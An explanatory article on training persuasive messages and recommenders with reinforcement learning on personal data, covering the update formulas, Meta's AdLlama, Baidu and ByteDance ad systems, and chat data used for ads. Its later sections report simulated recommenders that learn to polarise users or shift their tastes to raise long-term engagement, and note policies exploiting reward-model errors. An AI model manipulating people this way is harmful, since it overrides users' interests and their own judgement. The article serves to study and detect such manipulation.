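# Reinforcement learning on personal data to make messages more persuasive: how it works, what it risks and how it can be detected

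## How a persuader is trained on personal data

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a score for how well the action turned out, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The system is a persuader if its actions are messages and the score measures whether the recipient clicked, gave money or changed their mind. If it also has facts about each recipient, it can learn which words work on which people. Companies and researchers have built such systems, or parts of them, for news sites, fundraising, health coaching and political debate.

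A persuader that learns from millions of responses may find weaknesses in people that no salesperson would have time to find, and a recipient who sees one message cannot compare it with what other people received. How much the personal data adds to a message's persuasiveness is hard to say and differs from case to case. An attribute is a fact about a person that a system holds or infers, such as age, political views, personality or a past click. A profile is the set of attributes and history that a system uses to represent one person. Personalisation means fitting a message to the recipient's attributes.

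### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits weaknesses in it. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) divide persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. They admit that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", and give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and, in the same conversation, shames the client about their body.

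Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves the word persuasion for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, which excludes manipulation. Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts into three rough families: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure short of coercion. Each has trouble with ordinary cases. Defining manipulation as hidden influence, a popular version of the bypassing view, covers framing effects but leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which the target notices. Defining it as trickery leaves out peer pressure. If every non-rational influence counts, a graphic warning about smoking is manipulation, which few people would accept.

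Many definitions of manipulation depend on what the manipulator intends, and it is unclear whether a language model intends anything. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues (2023) separate four aspects of manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. In their sense, an incentive depends on how the reward changes when the person changes, so an outsider can check for one without deciding whether the system has intentions. They expect such incentives to be common wherever a system can easily influence people. For instance, a recommender system may get more engagement by making its users more predictable, even if nobody designed it to change them.

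On most of these accounts, personalisation is not harmful in itself. El-Sayed and colleagues find little inherent harm in it and point out that fitting an argument to the listener can be part of arguing well. Someone with a history of burnout, for example, has particular reasons to take a break from work. But knowing about the listener also makes manipulation more effective. A system that knows a person is prone to anxiety can frighten them more easily.

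### One message, one recipient

A charity's system might hold a profile, x, of a 58-year-old woman who lives in the countryside and gave to an animal shelter last year. A policy, the rule that turns a situation into a message, takes x and produces a message y. The policy is usually a language model, which gives every possible text a probability and draws one, so the same profile can lead to different messages. Training is meant to raise the reward r(x, y), which here is 1 if the woman then gives and 0 if she does not.

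Next comes the update, a small change to the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models with human judgements, derives the standard form. For a single message it comes to this:

change in weights = step size × (r(x, y) − b) × gradient of log π(y | x)

The term π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gave to message y for profile x, and the gradient is the direction in which the weights must move to make that message more probable. The baseline b is typically an average of recent rewards. If one recipient in twenty gives, b is 0.05. The reward minus the baseline is then 0.95 after a gift, which produces a large update that makes the policy more likely to write that sort of message to that sort of person. If the recipient doesn't give, the difference is −0.05, which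 produces a small update in the opposite direction. One update means little, since the woman might have given anyway. Over many thousands of recipients, these chance effects tend to cancel out, and the policy shifts towards the messages that do bring in money.

The objective behind all these updates is to maximise the expected reward:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)]

where E is the average over all recipients x and over the messages y that the policy writes to them. Truth and the recipient's own interests play no part in this formula unless the designer puts them into r. A sound argument and a guilt trip that raise the same money earn the same reward, so the disputed line between persuasion and manipulation has no counterpart in the training signal.

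Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. As Lambert explains, a language model starts this training with many abilities that its developers want to keep, and unrestrained optimisation can ruin them. The usual objective is E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π, π₀), where π₀ is the model before this training, D measures how far the probabilities of the new model, π, have moved from the old ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the new model's language close to the original's, but it does not ensure honesty, because a misleading message that the original model would readily have written incurs almost no penalty.

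Real donations are also slow and expensive to collect, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict the reward that a message would earn. They then use its predictions to train the policy, which can try millions of messages without sending them to anyone. However, the policy may learn to exploit the reward model's errors, a problem Lambert discusses as over-optimisation.

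### One step, many steps, and selection

The charity's problem has one step, with one profile, one message and one reward. When the system uses information about the person to choose from a set of options, this kind of problem is called a contextual bandit, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes the loop for Yahoo's front page. The algorithm observes the current user and the available articles, picks an article, and receives a payoff of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. It then revises its estimates and moves to the next visitor.

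The algorithm learns nothing about the articles it did not show. It therefore has to explore by sometimes showing a visitor an article that it estimates to be worse, to test that estimate. A persuader also has to explore, which makes some recipients test subjects for messages that it does not yet predict will work. Li and colleagues compared their contextual method with a context-free bandit, which ignores who the user is and looks for the article with the best overall click rate. On recorded traffic of more than 33 million events, the contextual method got 12.5% more clicks.

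*Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and Islambouli, 2026) reports a study in which 54 people received daily messages about physical activity for four weeks. In one condition, a contextual bandit picked the behaviour-change technique and a language model wrote the text around it. Participants found messages from a language model much more helpful than fixed templates, but letting the bandit choose the technique did not improve their ratings. When the language model chose the technique, it relied heavily on a single one. The sample is small, and ratings of helpfulness don't show whether people exercised more, so the study is better evidence about how to divide the work between a bandit and a language model than about how well such systems persuade.

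In a conversation the system makes a series of choices, and each reply changes what comes next. The situation that the policy reads is then the profile together with everything both sides have said so far. Training credits each reply with the rewards that follow it as well as its own:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A question that earns nothing at the moment can now be worth asking, because the answer may reveal an attribute that makes a later appeal succeed. Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, built a persuader of this type that renews its estimate of the other party's personality at every turn. Most training of language models on human feedback does not go so far. Lambert notes that it normally treats a whole reply as a single action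 with a single reward, which is the bandit form again.

A system can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-k selection, the policy writes k candidate replies, the reward model scores them, and the system sends the one with the highest score. Suppose, for illustration, that one reply in twenty would move a given person. A single reply then has a 5% chance of being such a reply, while a batch of ten independent replies has a 40% chance of containing at least one. The larger batch helps only if the reward model can identify the right reply. Lambert stresses that this procedure leaves the underlying model unchanged, so an inspector who examined the language model's weights would find an ordinary model. Evidence of the selection for persuasiveness would be in the reward model and the discarded replies.

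### Where personal data can enter

Personal data can reach a persuader at three places, and each leaves a different trace.

The most obvious place to use personal data is the input to the policy, where the system gives the language model all or part of a person's profile before the model writes. The profile can come from a database or be inferred from the conversation. In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for persuasive dialogue, a separate model infers a profile of the client from the conversation so far and passes it to the persuader. This made persuasion more successful, especially when the profiling model had been trained with reinforcement learning. The reward in that training was based mainly on how closely the inferred profile matched the real one, so the training improved the profiling model's inferences about the client, and the persuader could stay unchanged.

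Personal data can also enter training through the reward model, where it is less visible. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses data from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any comment that changes it. The paper's system searches a user's old posts for material relevant to the opinion, condenses it into a short profile, and predicts whether a given comment will change that user's mind. With one large open model as the predictor, the profile raised the F1 score from 33% to 47%. F1 combines the share of predicted successes that were real with the share of real successes the model caught.

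That is a real improvement on a modest base. The same predictor improved less on another measure, the chance that it ranks a successful comment above an unsuccessful one, which rose from about 65% to 68% (guessing gives 50%). With GPT-4o mini as the predictor, the F1 score rose slightly and the ranking got slightly worse. Several older ways of summarising a user's history all scored far below a predictor with no profile when used with GPT-4o mini. Park and colleagues did not build a persuader, but best-of-k selection needs a predictor of this kind. With that method, someone who read only the instructions given to the language model that writes the messages would find no personal data in them.

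A system can also use personal data to choose which message each person sees. The messages themselves may be generic, as the articles on Yahoo's front page were, with the profile used only to match them to people. No single message then looks personal, and only a comparison between recipients would expose the pattern. Advertisers have long matched messages to people this way, and clicks can also be used to train the model that writes the text.

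### Aggregate and individual reward

Whether a system with access to user profiles learns which messages persuade which users depends on the reward, as a small example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 60% of users are type A and 40% are type B, and that two messages on a policy question shift their opinions by the following amounts in percentage points (pp), where one point is one step on a scale from 0 to 100.

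| | Type A (60%) | Type B (40%) | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | 6 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Message 2 | 2 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Best message for each type | 6 | 5 | 5.6 |

An aggregate reward is an average over many recipients, so it carries no information about any one of them. Training on it uses only the right-hand column, where message 1 scores 4.0 and message 2 scores 3.2. The policy therefore learns to send message 1 to everyone, including the type B users whom it barely moves. An individual reward is linked to one recipient's attributes. Message 1 then scores 6 against message 2's 2 for a type A profile, but 1 against 5 for a type B profile, so the policy can learn to send message 1 to type A users and message 2 to type B users.

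The objective J(π) is also an average over recipients, but individual and aggregate rewards differ in when the averaging happens. With an individual reward, each update pairs one person's response with that person's profile, and the average emerges over many updates. With an aggregate reward, the designer averages the responses first, so the pairing is lost before training begins. An individual reward can only produce personalized messages if the policy or the selection step reads the profile. Otherwise the system cannot treat two people differently and ends up with the best single message, as it would with an aggregate reward.

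A language model given a person's profile may adapt its tone even if its reinforcement learning used only an aggregate reward, because its training text includes many examples of how people talk to pensioners and to students. A tailored message therefore shows that the system received the profile, but not that it learned from people's responses which tailoring works. To establish that, an investigator needs the training records or a measurement of the effects.

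Ordinary training on human feedback pools everyone's judgements into one reward model. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives a simple example in which one user prefers a formal reply and another a casual one, so the shared model scores the two replies about equally and neither user is satisfied. Each user provides too little data to train a separate reward model. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) proposes a compromise in which the model learns a common set of features from many people's data, then learns only how much weight a new user gives to each.

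In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), a related method used fewer than ten answers from a new user to predict that user's preferences 10 to 15% better than a single shared reward did, while separate models for each user performed poorly. These works aim to give people replies that they like, but the same mathematics could be applied to records of who changed their mind instead of records of who preferred what. The results on preferences do not show whether susceptibility to persuasion has the same convenient structure as taste in replies.

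### The most that personalisation can add

The table also yields an upper limit on what personalisation is worth. Take the average of each person's best effect and subtract the effect of the best single message:

gain = E[maxₘ r(x, m)] − maxₘ E[r(x, m)]

where m runs over the available messages and r(x, m) is the effect of message m on a person with profile x. Matching each type to its best message gives 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.6 pp. The best single message gives 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4.0. The gain is 1.6 pp.

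Suppose the invented numbers were different, so that message 1 moves type A by 6 and type B by 4, and message 2 moves them by 5 and 4.5. Message 1 is still the best single message, with an average effect of 5.2, and matching each type to its best message raises the average to 5.4. The gain from matching has fallen to 0.2, although each type still has its own best message. These messages are more persuasive on average than the first set, but personal data adds almost nothing to their effect.

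Even when people respond differently to messages, matching messages to them helps only if the best message differs from person to person. *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?* (Shchetkina and Berman, 2024) illustrates this with two hypothetical experiments in which a shop sends customers one of two text messages and records their spending. Income changes customers' responses by the same amount in both experiments. In the first, average spending is 24.5 with one message and 26.5 with the other, but the message with the lower average works better on customers with higher incomes. Choosing each customer's message by income raises the average to 26.9, which is 0.4 more than sending everyone the message with the higher average. In the second, the averages are 19.5 and 31.5, and the same message works better at every income, so matching gains nothing.

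In their model, the gain depends on three properties of the population and the messages. It grows when people vary more in their response to the same message. It shrinks when the people who respond well to one message also respond well to the others, and when one message is far better on average than the rest. Adding messages can even lower the gain, presumably because a larger set is more likely to contain one that works on nearly everybody.

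The formula assumes that the system always knows a person's type. If, in the example with a gain of 1.6, it identifies each type correctly 80% of the time, type A users average 5.2 and type B users 4.2. The overall average is 4.8, so half the gain is lost. At 60% accuracy the average is 4.0, the same as sending everyone message 1, and at lower accuracy using the profile gives a worse result than that. This is one reason to consider the profile's accuracy when reading claims about personalised persuasion.

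The measured benefit of tailoring a message also depends on what the tailored message is compared with. Comparing it with no message, or with a randomly chosen one, mixes the effect of a good message with the effect of matching the message to the person. The political advertising study that MIT News described used a stricter comparison, the single ad that its researchers expected to persuade best across the whole population. Gains measured this way vary widely, from 4% to 18% in the two vaccination campaigns that Shchetkina and Berman analysed.

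A small average gain can result from a large effect on a few people. If tailored messages shift users 0.2 pp further on average than the best single message, they may shift everyone slightly further, or they may shift 1% of users 20 pp further and the rest no further.

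## Advertising text trained on clicks

The clearest deployed case of reinforcement learning on a measure of persuasion comes from Facebook. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes AdLlama, a language model that Meta trained to write ads that more people click on. The measure is the click-through rate, the number of clicks divided by the number of times the ad was shown. A click is weak evidence of persuasion, since many people click and buy nothing. Jiang and colleagues regard purchases as the true goal, but purchases are so rare that the data on them were too noisy to train on.

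AdLlama works inside a Meta tool that suggests variations of an ad the advertiser has typed. The advertiser can select, edit or ignore the suggestions, and can use up to five texts per ad. When Meta launched the tool in November 2023, the model behind it had been trained to imitate existing ads that a larger language model had rewritten, following instructions such as "make actionable" or "pose as a question". A later version also learned from rewrites by human contractors, but neither version was trained on click data.

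### From pairs of ads to a reward model

Click-through rates depend on more than an ad's text. They differ between restaurants and estate agents, and between two ads for the same restaurant with different photographs. Meta could separate the effect of the text from these other factors because many advertisers already tested several handwritten texts for one ad while keeping the image, title and audience settings the same. Jiang and colleagues turned these records into pairs and marked the text with the higher click-through rate as the preferred one. They kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that had each been shown at least 2,000 times, which left about 7 million pairs.

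The reward model learns to give each text y, written in response to a prompt x, a score r(x, y). Its training uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for contests between two options:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a text that leads by one point has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed winners as probable as possible. Since only the difference between the scores matters, anything that raises both click-through rates equally, such as an attractive photograph, does not affect the comparison. A model that predicted the click-through rate of a single text was worse at ranking similar texts.

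The reward model picked the winner in about 57% of pairs it had not seen before, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of its errors are probably due to noise in the data. A text with a click-through rate of 3% gets about 60 clicks from 2,000 views, give or take 8 by chance, so the weaker of two similar texts will often get more clicks.

The pairs may also measure more than the appeal of the text. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference within a pair to the text, because everything else about the ad is the same. But El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues found in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* that Meta's delivery system decides who sees an ad partly based on its text. A text can therefore win because it appeals to people or because the system showed it to people who click more. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe the click-through rate as a summary of how an ad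 interacts with "both the delivery system and Facebook users".

### The training objective

With the reward model in place, Meta trained the language model to maximise

E[r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π₀) − α · length(y)]

where x is the prompt and y is the variation that the model writes. The first term is the reward model's score. The second is the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, here the one trained by imitation, with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence as the measure of distance. The third term subtracts a little for every token, or word fragment, because the model otherwise tended to write longer and longer ads. The weights β and α set the strength of the two penalties.

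None of the three terms concerns accuracy, so this design relies on the advertiser to catch false claims. The advertiser, who also wants clicks, must select a text before anyone else sees it.

Training could reliably raise the reward model's score, but after a certain point the ads became repetitive or irrelevant, a problem called over-optimisation. To address this, Jiang and colleagues chose among saved versions of the model by scoring them with a second reward model, trained on different data, and asking people to compare a small number of texts.

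### The test on Facebook

Between 16 February and 25 April 2024, Meta ran a randomised A/B test on 34,849 US advertisers. About half had AdLlama in their text tool and the rest had the improved imitation model. Together they created about 640,000 ad variations. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate (p = 0.0296), roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%, or two more clicks per thousand views.

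The size of the effect is uncertain. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6% to 13%. Dividing total clicks by total views, without adjusting for differences between advertisers, gives click rates of 3.04% and 3.44%. The relative difference between them is about 13%, at the top of that range. Several other statistical models gave results consistent with the main one.

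The test compared AdLlama with another language model, so the 6.7% is the improvement from adding reinforcement learning to an AI copywriter. The test did not measure whether either model writes better ads than people do. The figure covers all the ads of this type that an advertiser created during the test, including those that used none of the tool's text.

Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations (19.9 on average instead of 16.8) but not more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The increase also makes the main result harder to interpret, because it gave the delivery system more texts to choose from, which could raise the click-through rate even if the average text were no better.

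### Where the personal data was

AdLlama received no information about the people who would read its ads. Its reward was aggregate, since each label in the training data came from thousands of views and contained no information about who had clicked. The personalisation came from the delivery system, which chooses which ad to show a user by weighing the advertiser's bid, the predicted chance that the user will engage, and the quality of the ad.

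Instagram has used a newer version of the model that makes such predictions since the last quarter of 2025, according to Meta's engineering blog. The model processes long records of a user's behaviour, has on the order of a trillion parameters, and must respond in about a tenth of a second. Meta reports that it raised conversions (purchases or other actions that the advertiser wants) by 3% and click-through rates by 5% among the users who received it. The earlier ranking system used for comparison was also personalised, so these gains do not show how much personal data contributes in total.

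Meta's published accounts describe two separate learning systems. The ranking system learns which ads suit which users, and the text model learns which wording gets clicks on average. Data on who clicked on what reaches the text model only as a click-through rate.

### Writing for the person

*HLLM-Creator* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes a ByteDance system that uses profiles of users to write titles for search ads on Douyin, the company's Chinese counterpart to TikTok. One language model converts the title of each ad a user has clicked on into a list of numbers. A second model condenses up to 500 of these lists into one that represents the user. A third takes this profile, together with the advertiser's own title and selling points, and writes a new title.

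Some of the resulting titles are personalized by naming the reader's group, as in "a must-have for office workers". Others change the selling point to suit the reader, so a user who cares about quality of life reads that a product is healthy and smart, but not that its price is low.

One of the tasks used to train the profile is predicting whether a user clicked on a given ad. The model that writes the titles learns by imitating examples. Few advertisers write different titles for different people, so the researchers had a language model write the examples based on users' click histories. They then discarded about three quarters of them for containing invented claims. The system uses no reinforcement learning, so the writing model gets no reward when someone clicks on its titles.

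Writing a separate title for every user and ad would cost too much, so ByteDance sorts users into 256 clusters and writes a title for the centre of each cluster that suits the ad. Another part of the system then selects a title for each search. In an online test, adding the personalised titles raised ByteDance's overall advertiser score by 0.476%. For ads where the system selected a personalised title, the click-through rate was 1.789% higher than when it had to use the best other title. The other titles included AI-written ones, some fitted to the user's search, so this is a fairly strict test of what the profile added, though part of the gain may come from having more titles to choose from.

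The Chinese retailer JD.com has worked on ads tailored to individual users. In *Design Your Ad*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that click-through rates reflect only average preferences. Their model, Uni-AdGen, creates an image and a text together, guided by ten products the user has clicked on. In training, it learns to reproduce another ad the same user clicked on.

This too is imitation, but it comes close to using an individual reward. It amounts to setting r − b to 1 in the reinforcement learning update formula for every ad the person clicked on and ignoring the ads they passed over. It involves no trial and error, because sellers supplied the ads and the model is never trained on how people respond to its own.

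Xu and colleagues tested the model offline on 500 users. They used BLEU to measure how closely the wording of the model's ad matched the ad the user had clicked on. The model scored 0.225 without any history and 0.435 with the full method. It scored 0.427 with past clicks picked at random, so almost all the improvement came from having some history. A close match to an old ad does not show that the user would click on the new one.

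### Training on conversions

Baidu, China's largest search company, uses reinforcement learning without a personal profile. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RELATE*, trained a model to write search ads that lead to conversions. It reads the user's search query and information about the ad. For each query it writes five texts, and a reward model predicts how likely a viewer is to click and then convert. Training then compares the five texts with one another:

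advantage = (reward of this text − average reward of the five) / standard deviation of the five

The advantage replaces r − b in the update, so a text becomes more probable only if it gets a higher reward than the alternatives for the same query. The total reward also includes scores for quality and variety. To see what each reward did, Wang and colleagues added them one at a time and recorded the results after 150 training steps.

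| Rewards used in training | Predicted conversion rate | Variety | Semantic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format only | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| Conversions added | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| Variety added | 0.320% | 0.894 | 0.621 |
| Semantic quality added | 0.184% | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| Same rewards, with some penalties applied to specific words | 0.203% | 0.965 | 0.939 |

Semantic quality covers relevance, factual correctness and the avoidance of risky content such as exaggerated or misleading claims. Rewarding the model mainly for predicted conversions more than tripled the predicted conversion rate but lowered semantic quality by a quarter. Adding semantic quality to the reward later restored it, but reduced the predicted conversion rate from 0.320% to 0.184%. Some of the lost conversions may never have been real, since a model trained this way also learns to exploit the reward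 model's errors.

In an online test, the full system raised the conversion rate by 9.19% over an older Baidu model. A model trained only by imitation had raised it by 5.25%, which suggests that reinforcement learning and the new rewards together raised it by about another 3.7%. Baidu's automated screening for compliance with advertising rules passed 94% of the full system's texts and 83% of the imitation model's.

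*INTERACTOR* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes another Baidu system, which has written longer ad descriptions for more than 140,000 advertisers since late May 2026. Baidu retrains the system's click predictor every day on new user logs, so the reward follows changes in what people click on. Two other models check each draft, one for useful knowledge and one for consistency with the advertiser's web page, and give feedback on what to fix. The consistency score was 0.872, compared with 0.726 for Baidu's previous reinforcement learning model, and the predicted click-through rate was 12.4%, compared with 12.3%. Consistency improved here without reducing predicted clicks, which makes the losses in the RELATE experiment look less inevitable.

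A search query reveals what someone wants at that moment, but Baidu's text models receive the same input from any two people who type the same words. None of these companies describes using reinforcement learning to train a writing model that receives a personal profile. ByteDance and JD.com give the model a profile but train it by imitation, while Meta and Baidu use reinforcement learning without a profile. Combining the two may not be hard, since Jiang and colleagues mention personalised email campaigns as an easy extension of their method.

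### A field test of personalised ads

As ordinary advertisers on Meta's platforms, El Fraihi and colleagues tested personalised text written by language models that had not been trained on clicks. The ads promoted a travel article from *The Guardian* to four groups in the UK: women, men, adults aged 18 to 24, and adults over 55. The researchers split each group between five versions of the ad. One had an image and no text, one had a text with broad appeal, and three had texts tailored to the group. The first tailored text adopted the group's supposed way of speaking, the second introduced themes associated with the group, and the third stressed the parts of the article most likely to interest it.

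None of the tailored texts significantly raised engagement (likes, comments, shares and similar actions) overall. Among older adults, the text written the way they supposedly speak did significantly worse than the broad text. Of the people each text reached, 14% engaged with the tailored one and 19% with the broad one. In a separate survey of 800 people, men, women and young adults all preferred the broad text, but this preference made no measurable difference on the platform.

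These results are evidence against large benefits from demographic tailoring, but they don't rule out small ones. Each version reached only about 480 to 820 people, too few to detect a gain the size of AdLlama's. Meta's testing tool also doesn't run a true experiment, because within each group the delivery system still chooses people it predicts will engage.

The researchers then removed all audience settings and let Meta decide who would see each ad. Men made up 62.7% of the audience for the version without text. A text in a style meant for women reduced that share to 54.4%. One of the texts for young adults raised their share from 40.9% to 49.1%, but two of the three texts for older adults cut their share from 14.1% to about 8%. Tailoring had a clearer effect on who saw the ad than on how people responded to it.

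### Chat histories as advertising data

Conversations with chatbots are now another source of personal data for choosing ads. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's interactions with its AI features to personalise posts and ads in most regions. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking may start to see ads for hiking boots. The company says it does not use conversations about topics such as religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin or trade union membership to show people ads, but it does not name debt or divorce among these topics.

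*Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) tracked the change in Facebook's privacy policy. The interactions include users' prompts, the replies, any feedback, and what other people tell Meta's AI about a user. Users can adjust their ad preferences but cannot opt out, according to The Keyword's *Meta to use AI interactions to personalize ads*. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, complains that Meta disclosed this use of chats two years after launching the AI features, and that its email to users contained only a brief notice.

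OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT to adults on its Free and Go plans in the United States on 9 February 2026, and had extended them to several other countries by August. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and the user's earlier interactions with ads. If a user switches personalisation off, the system relies mainly on the current conversation, according to the help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. OpenAI does not place ads near conversations about health, mental health or politics.

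Advertisers supply the text of the ads in ChatGPT. OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, states that the system selects ads by "expected relevance and outcomes". It also states that advertisers can pay to optimise for views, clicks or conversions. Each view or click is also used to assess how well the advertising works, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*.

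Both companies say they use chat data to help choose which ad a person sees, and neither describes using it to write the ad. OpenAI also states that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and do not influence its answers. This separation matters for persuasion because a chat model rewarded for ad clicks would have access to the user's profile and conversation as well as an incentive to get clicks.

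### What an outsider can see

Users can see the ad, its label and the page it leads to. ChatGPT also lets them look up why they received an ad and which topics the system has recorded for them. Advertisers see somewhat more. Meta gives them breakdowns by age and gender, which let El Fraihi and colleagues show that an ad's wording changes its audience. OpenAI gives them only totals, such as views and clicks.

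Outsiders cannot see what reward an ad-writing model was trained on. Two texts for the same product look much alike whether the model learned from clicks, conversions or examples, so a public archive of ads would not be enough to tell which. Outsiders know about AdLlama's reward and its effect on clicks because Meta published them.

A paired-profile test compares what two test users receive when they differ in one attribute. With AdLlama, it could show that the two users see different ads, but the delivery system would cause that difference. On Douyin, it could find two titles for the same product, which would be direct evidence of tailored text. Identical titles would prove little, because both test users might belong to the same one of the 256 clusters.

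Outsiders could also check OpenAI's claim that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. They would ask it the same questions from accounts with and without ads, and look for answers that favour the advertisers' products. They would need to ask each question many times, because the answers vary anyway. But only the platform can test whether personalised ads lead people to buy more, because that requires withholding the personalisation from a random group of users.

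## Recommender systems that change what users want

AdLlama and Baidu's models were rewarded for each ad separately. A recommender system, which picks the posts, videos or articles in a feed, serves the same user repeatedly, and its operator may care more about whether she is still watching next month than about her next click. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a growing trend of training recommenders by reinforcement learning on long-term engagement, including work by YouTube and Meta. When the reward is summed over weeks, a system can raise it by showing people what they already like, or by changing their tastes to ones that are easier to satisfy.

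### Two feeds for one user

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feed shows a user 100 videos a week. She clicks on 30% of gardening videos and 20% of celebrity gossip videos. A feed of gardening videos doesn't change her tastes, but a feed of gossip gets her interested in the people it covers, so her click rate on gossip rises by 5 percentage points a week until it reaches 50%.

| | Week 1 | Week 3 | Week 5 | Each of weeks 7 to 10 | Ten-week total |
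|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the gardening feed | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 300 |
| Clicks on the gossip feed | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 395 |
| Gossip feed, judged by her tastes in week 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 200 |

A system rewarded for immediate clicks picks gardening, because it starts at 30 and gossip starts at 20. A system rewarded for the ten-week total does better with gossip, whose running total passes gardening's in week 6. If later weeks count for less, gossip still wins as long as γ, the discount factor from the formula for long-term reward, is above about 0.71 per week.

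The gossip feed is worth 200 by the tastes she started with, well below gardening's 300, but it looks like the better feed by the tastes she ends up with. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this problem formally, allowing the same event to have different values under a person's earlier and later preferences. The numbers alone aren't enough to decide which preferences should count, because they could be identical if the second feed had introduced her to jazz instead, and few people would object to that.

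### An incentive hidden by the training method

Even a recommender trained only to predict the next click can change its users. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike showed this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), using a simulated news site. A small neural network predicted which type of article each user would click on, and its prediction determined the top article. The simulation made users more interested in whatever topic they saw at the top. It also made each type of user visit more often if they liked the top article and less often if they disliked it.

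In some runs, the researchers added population-based training, which trains many copies of a model at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. They used 20 copies and repeated the comparison 20 times. With this added, predictions became accurate sooner, the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The site typically ended up with a single type of user after a few hundred steps. When models with the same accuracy were compared, those trained this way caused more change than the others only once accuracy passed 60%.

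Each copy learned from immediate results, but the selection step compared copies after they had been running for a while, which favored those whose earlier choices had made their users more predictable. Krueger and colleagues call this incentive "hidden" because it already existed, but ordinary training did not lead the system to act on it. A company applies similar selection when it tests several versions of a feed for a month and keeps the most successful one.

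The simulation's main assumption is that users' interests drift. The results show that selection can speed up this drift, but they don't show how easily real people's interests change. The researchers also tried rotating the copies between separate groups of users, so that no copy would benefit from its own past influence. This worked in two simpler tests but not on the simulated news site.

### Learning which way to push each user

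In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021, final version 2023), Kasirzadeh and Evans gave the recommender an explicit long-term reward. They use "user tampering" to mean a policy that manipulates people's opinions through its recommendations to get more engagement later. They simulated five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, who each received 30 articles from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user, for instance, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Each article from the opposing side raised a partisan user's chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%.

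The researchers used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-term reward of each option in each situation. With left-wing users, the learned policy spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which the users were now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Polarising the centrist user would not have increased the reward, so the policy mostly recommended articles that matched that user's existing preferences.

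The only personal data was a count of which articles the user had seen and clicked on. This was enough for one policy to push different users in opposite directions, including simulated users it had not been trained on.

Polarising users brought only a small gain in reward. A simple rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with the source that had done best, earned a similar reward. Yet repeated training runs kept producing the polarising policy. In this simulation, a designer could have avoided tampering while losing little reward, but would first have had to check for it.

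The strategy works only if articles from the opposing side polarise people. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this assumption on field research but describe their version as greatly simplified. The users in their model also cannot resist the recommender's influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who respond to a drift in their opinions by consuming less of what the system recommends, after which they may return to their original views. Such users would reduce the system's long-term reward from changing them.

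### Predicting the shift before launch

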